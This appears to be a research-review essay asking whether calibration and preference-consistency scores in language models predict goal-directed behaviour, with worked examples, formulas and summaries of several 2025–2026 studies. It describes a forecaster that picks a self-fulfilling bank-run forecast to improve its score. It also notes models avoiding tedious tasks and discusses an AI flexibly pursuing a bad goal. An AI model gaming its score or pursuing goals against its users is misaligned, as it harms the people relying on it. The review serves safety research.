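Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. For a family planning a picnic, a dry outing might be worth 10, a wet one −10, and staying home 0. Going has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so they go. For a couple planning an outdoor wedding, a dry day might also be worth 10, but rain −50. The expected utility is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, so they rent a hall. The forecast is equally good for both. The forecaster doesn't need to want anything, and could be a table of past rainfall.

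Some forecasters may have accuracy as a goal, but a good score can't establish that they do. A forecaster that pursues a good score would differ from one that merely reports a probability when the forecast affects the event. Suppose that announcing a 99% chance of a bank run frightens depositors and makes the chance 99%, while announcing 10% calms them and makes it 10%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the more dangerous one has the better expected Brier score, about 0.01 compared with 0.09 (lower is better). A forecaster that chose what to announce to get the best possible score would say 99% and cause the run. One that merely reported a probability might settle on either number, and calibration couldn't distinguish the two forecasters.

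Goals don't require coherent beliefs either. A gambler whose probabilities for a two-horse race add up to 110% is still trying to win money, but will be worse at it. So a model's Dutch book score alone is nearly useless as a measure of how goal-directed the model is.

### What preference scores can show

Tests of preferences are more relevant, but they have a similar limit. If a model's budget choices contain no contradictions, some utility function fits them. Andrews points out that many functions will fit the same finite set of choices, and that passing the test doesn't restrict which objective the model has. A model that ranks 100 outcomes consistently might work to bring about the ones it ranks highest, or it might only give consistent answers when someone asks.

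A stricter test would combine beliefs and preferences. Andrews notes that a model could have coherent probabilities and rational preferences but fail to integrate them. For example, it might give a recession a 70% chance and then invest as if the chance were 20%. Andrews proposes a test based on a 2015 theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. The model repeatedly divides a budget among assets whose prices change and that each pay out in only one state of the world. It passes if a single set of probabilities and a single risk-averse or risk-neutral utility function could explain all its choices. A tester could then check whether those probabilities match the ones the model states. Success would show that the model's beliefs guide its choices in the test, which is necessary for pursuing a goal competently. The model could still be following instructions to invest well, though.

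Failing a preference test is probably more informative than passing one. Suppose 90% of goal-directed systems would pass a transitivity test, and so would 60% of systems without goals, because a simple formula or habit is enough to pass. A pass would multiply the odds that a system is goal-directed by only 1.5, whereas a failure would divide them by four. The percentages are made up, but the asymmetry holds whenever most systems of both kinds pass. The argument applies only to failures that don't come from position bias.

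If there is separate evidence that a system works toward certain outcomes, consistent preferences over those outcomes suggest it will pursue them effectively, because it will waste less effort undoing its own work. A rise in its consistency score would then be a reason to take its goals more seriously, whether they are good or bad. Without such evidence, the same rise could come from better arithmetic, less position bias or a stronger tendency to repeat earlier answers.

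## Do rationality scores predict goal-directed behaviour in practice?

A consistency score could be a useful warning sign if more consistent models tended to pursue goals more, although it can't prove that a model has goals. So far there is little evidence that they do. In the most direct experiment, models with very consistent preferences didn't do better work when it would lead to an outcome they preferred. However, preferences do affect the advice models give and the tasks they choose. Nobody has yet separated the effect of consistency from that of general ability.

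### Comparing results with ability

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by also testing the skills that a task requires one at a time. Their score is:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

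A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A model with poor skills can still score 1 if it does as well as its skills allow.

The tests take place in a simple text-based world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10%, so a good estimate takes several readings. When there are three blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks is 15 cm tall on average, and a tower of the two tallest is 16.25 cm on average.

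To find out what a model could achieve, the researchers ask it only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 towers by adding errors of this size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that would look tallest. If the simulated towers averaged 16.2 cm and the model's real ones 15.9 cm, its score would be 0.9 / 1.2, or 0.75. In the other tasks, the model must divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupt it.

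Most of the eight models, all released by early 2025, fell short of their abilities on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but it kept measuring each one only once and built a poor tower. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its results improved but stayed well below what its skills allowed.

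The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and in a similar order for how persistently they rebuilt a collapsed tower. The ranking did not simply follow skill, since GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers to a given plan but did no better than the others when it also had to make the plan. These results suggest that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait that differs from ability, although eight models is a small sample.

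The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If the model is equally careless on both, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The score also covers only goals the user sets. Tests of preferences measure which outcomes a model favors without instructions, so a model could do well on both kinds of test for unrelated reasons.

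### Predicting behavior from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take a different approach, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. They compare two predictions of the system's actions. One treats every available action as equally likely. The other assumes that the system favors actions with higher expected utility:

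Predicted probability of an action = exp(β × its expected utility) / sum of the same expression over all available actions

Here β is how reliably the system picks the better action, and a β of zero means it chooses at random. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses whichever β predicts best:

MEG = average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of available actions)]

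In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on a desire for cheese also gives the mouse an 80% chance of running toward it. The average logarithm of the probability predicted for the mouse's choice is 0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2), or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always ran toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always ran away from it would get the same score, because reliable avoidance also counts as a goal.

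The same animal can score low on one measure and high on the other. Suppose the mouse can't see the cheese and always follows its sense of smell, which is right only 80% of the time. A tester who records only where the cheese is and where the mouse goes would still calculate a MEG of 0.19. On the measure from Everitt and colleagues, the mouse would score 1, because it does as well as its sense of smell allows.

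MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on simulated agents that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. Scores fell toward zero as the agents' moves became more random. They also fell when the target area was larger, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to.

The result depends heavily on which outcomes the tester considers. If a goal can be about the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, just as the twitching robot in the previous section counts as a perfect maximizer. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. A tester would have to look at effects outside the text, such as whether a program works at the end of a task, and try out other ways of behaving in the same environment.

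### Offering models what they prefer

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is the most direct test of whether consistent preferences motivate models. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another from a terminal illness. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a utility function to each model's choices. On average, these functions correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, so the preferences were highly consistent.

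The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In each pair of prompts, one promised an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other promised one from the bottom third. A panel of three AI judges compared the two pieces of writing in each of the 8,400 pairs without seeing the promised outcomes.

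The researchers also compared several other pairs of prompts to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice the difference.

| Prompt | Compared with | How often the judges preferred the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
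| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The preferred outcome gave no clear advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while asking the models to make an effort improved the writing in 25 of them. The models had room to improve, since asking for effort easily beat the ordinary prompt, but the preferred outcomes produced no better work than that prompt. Larger differences in utility didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays. An advantage of two or three percentage points is still possible, but it would be much smaller than the effect of asking for more effort.

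The harmful outcomes made the models' writing worse even though they were as imaginary as the sponsor, so disbelief in the sponsor does not seem to explain the results. The researchers had picked those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. This suggests that models respond to certain trained cues and do not generally work toward whatever they rank highly.

The experiment shows that consistent preferences aren't enough to motivate a model. It can't show whether more consistent models are more motivated, because all seven were about equally consistent, with average prediction accuracies between 93% and 96%. Testing this would require some models with much less consistent preferences.

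### Where preferences do affect behavior

Preferences have a much stronger effect on advice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models rank 72 possible donation recipients, then asked them in separate conversations which of two recipients a user should give money to. The rankings matched the advice almost perfectly, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused to give advice more often when they had ranked the recipients low.

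The effect nearly disappeared when the models had to do a task to help the recipients. In one test, a correct answer to a reading question would supposedly help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they ranked highly, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. For one of the first two, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least favored recipients to 89.5% for its most favored. Slama and colleagues detected no effect on longer tasks that involved using a computer, but they note that these tests were too small to rule out a modest one.

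The strong result for advice is less surprising than it looks because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions. A model could answer both from the same associations in its training data without caring who gets the money. An agent that wanted its favorites to receive more money would also try harder on the reading questions.

#### Choices that combine beliefs and preferences

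Medical decisions provide better evidence of something like a goal, because a good decision depends both on how likely an illness is and on how bad each mistake would be. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), models estimated the probability that a patient had an illness and separately decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers then looked for the penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions.

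For example, suppose the penalty is 5 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral. If the chance of illness is 20%, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 5 = 1 for ruling it out, 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for diagnosing it and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At 60%, the expected penalty for diagnosing falls to 0.4, so diagnosing becomes the best choice.

The table shows how often the models' decisions were the best ones under different sets of costs. For the last column, the researchers included the probability the model had given earlier in the decision prompt, and fitted the costs to the new decisions.

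| Model | Costs the model reported | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models were poor at describing their own priorities, but their decisions were fairly consistent with some set of priorities. Part of this consistency is trivial, since some models deferred in nearly every case on some problems, which a very low cost of deferral explains. The fitted costs also weren't stable. Adding a probability to the prompt made models behave as if deferral had a higher cost, even when the probability was the model's own estimate. Repeating a model's estimate back to it shouldn't change its priorities.

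Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved toward the requested ones, but some models adjusted too much or too little, and a minority of the changes were in the wrong direction. Even a goal that a user states in numbers may therefore affect a model's decisions imprecisely.

#### Carrying preferences from one setting to another

A goal should continue to guide behaviour when the situation changes. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested this with three games in which a player's own interests conflict with those of the group or the environment. They estimated how much weight each language model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Their statistical model also accounted for mistakes, short-sighted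 planning and a habit of repeating earlier actions, so that these wouldn't be counted as preferences.

Preferences estimated from 15 standard tests in behavioral economics didn't consistently predict how the models played the games. But estimates from one game helped predict play in the others, which suggests that models have some stable tendencies that the standard tests don't measure. These tendencies may have come largely from the prompts, which assigned the models 24 characters, each with its own priorities. So the result is better evidence that models can carry out assigned priorities in several settings than that they have goals of their own.

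A study can also miss a real connection between a test and behavior if the two are poorly matched. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* makes this point about personality questionnaires, which measure broad traits that predict specific behavior only weakly even in people. The objection is weaker against Zhou and Ackerman, because an agent that pursues an outcome should do whatever helps bring it about, including writing a better essay, even if essays barely resemble the original choices.

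### From beliefs to actions

Accurate beliefs may not guide a model's actions either. In the strategic games described earlier, Sobotka and colleagues used a probe to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. They found that a player who acted optimally on those beliefs would have done better than the model in about 95% of games.

The researchers tried to close this gap in two ways. First, they altered the model's internal activity to push it toward a particular belief, but its actions changed only a little. Second, they wrote the beliefs into the prompt, which influenced the model's actions more but didn't consistently improve its payoffs. Part of the problem was that models favored certain action letters regardless of the game, much as they favor the first or second option in tests of preferences.

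In some of these games, the best action doesn't depend on what the opponent does. In one example prompt, action B earns 9.6 points to A's 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 to A's 4.4 if the opponent plays B. B is always better, yet the game history in the prompt shows the player choosing A at least twice in eight rounds. If the model made those choices itself, the problem was how it turned payoffs into actions, and a better forecast of the opponent would not have helped.

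The 95% figure probably overstates the gap between models' beliefs and their actions. The researchers trained the probe on the right answers, so it may extract information that the network contains but never learned to use. The models in the main experiments were also fairly small and couldn't reason in writing before they acted. Still, a good score on calibration or Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee that a model will act sensibly on its probabilities.

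### Systematic and random errors

If a model consistently pursued the wrong goal, its errors should be systematic, with repeated attempts at a task going wrong in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is systematic and how much is random:

Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. On coding tasks, for example, the researchers ran each model many times and recorded which automatic tests its code passed. The table shows the calculation for a single test, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

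| Share of attempts that pass | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

A model with a high percentage can still be reliable overall. The model that passes 90% of the time is the most reliable of the three, but nearly all of its remaining error is random.

This kind of incoherence also differs from violating the probability axioms. GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts, for example, hardly varied between runs but were still open to a Dutch book.

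Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, coding and questions about AI safety. Errors were more random on questions where models reasoned for longer. To control for question difficulty, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors were still more random in the longer attempts, which were about as accurate as the shorter ones. But asking a model to reason more made its errors slightly less random in most cases. One possible explanation is that a model tends to write at length when its reasoning has gone wrong, while a larger reasoning budget gives it room to correct mistakes.

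As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the errors stayed about as random or became more so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

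Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments support this for tasks with a clear right answer, where a model has little reason to aim for anything else. But they expect capable models to make mostly systematic errors if developers reward the wrong thing in training. An AI that pursued a bad goal flexibly might also take a different route each time, so its actions would look random unless the tester measured the right outcome.

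### Signs that point the other way

More capable models seem to have stronger and more consistent preferences, and these preferences affect real choices. Wang and colleagues also let models choose between a shorter and a longer version of a task before doing it. Models picked the short version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Developers probably didn't train models to avoid boring work, since they often reward models for doing it.

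But choosing a task is a much weaker sign of goal-directedness than working toward an outcome. A model can pick the shorter list every time and never do anything else to avoid tedium, such as persuading the user to drop the task. A stronger test would put obstacles between the model and the task it prefers, then measure whether the model tries to get around them.

Models' growing success at long tasks is more important. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge evidence that larger models are better at these tasks, and a model can improve at them even as its errors become more random. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds in 90%. The second model would be far better at carrying out a plan even if all its remaining failures were random.

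A model that finishes a long task despite setbacks is goal-directed in the sense that Everitt and colleagues measure. The goal is still the user's, and the model can achieve it without consistent preferences about things like which countries' citizens to save. Progress on long tasks is therefore a good reason to expect more goal-directed systems, but it doesn't suggest that consistency scores will identify them.

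### Could general ability explain both?

Even if consistency and goal-directedness rise together, one may not cause the other. A more capable model is better at arithmetic and less likely to pick an option because of where it is listed, so it gets higher consistency scores. It is also better at planning and correcting mistakes, so it achieves more of its goals.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) identifies the same problem in behavioural tests, since a model that keeps failing may simply lack the ability. The researchers therefore tested an agent's basic skills first, then changed its surroundings without making the task harder. The agent handled these changes well, but harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected it. Everitt and colleagues' measure also corrects for ability, but MEG generally does not,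 as the example of the mouse with a poor sense of smell shows.

A partial correlation could remove some of the effect of ability. It measures how closely two scores are related among models of equal ability:

Partial correlation = (r_CG − r_CA × r_GA) / √((1 − r_CA²) × (1 − r_GA²))

Here C is consistency, G is goal-directedness, A is ability, and each r is an ordinary correlation between two of them. Suppose ability correlates at 0.67 with consistency, about what Wang and colleagues found for preference cycles, and at 0.80 with goal-directedness. If consistency and goal-directedness correlate at 0.55, the partial correlation is only 0.03, so ability explains almost all of the link. If they correlate at 0.75, the partial correlation is 0.48, and a substantial link remains.

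Telling these cases apart would take many models. With 20 models, the 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.03 would run from about −0.43 to 0.48. Researchers would need more than 80 models to have a good chance of detecting a true value of 0.3. Many available models also come from the same few families, so they aren't independent. The measure of ability is imperfect too, and if it missed a skill that helps with both tests, the partial correlation would be too high.

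Training experiments could give a clearer answer. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions for the same amount of time, but reward only one for consistent preferences. They would then check that the copies were still equally capable and compare how well each used its abilities on unrelated tasks. They could also repeat the experiment with the imaginary sponsor. If the more consistent copy began to write better when a preferred outcome was at stake, that would be good evidence that consistency makes a model more goal-directed. Training a model to persist at tasks and then measuring its consistency could show whether goal-directedness makes a model more consistent.

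None of the studies described here ran either test. Slama and colleagues left for future research the question of whether models act on their preferences more as those preferences become more consistent, and Everitt and colleagues did the same with training models to be more goal-directed. Dragonevskiy's experiments with a betting penalty show that developers can train for consistency, but the experiments used small models and dealt with probabilities rather than preferences. A useful experiment would need a model that is already good enough at long tasks for researchers to detect a change in its persistence.
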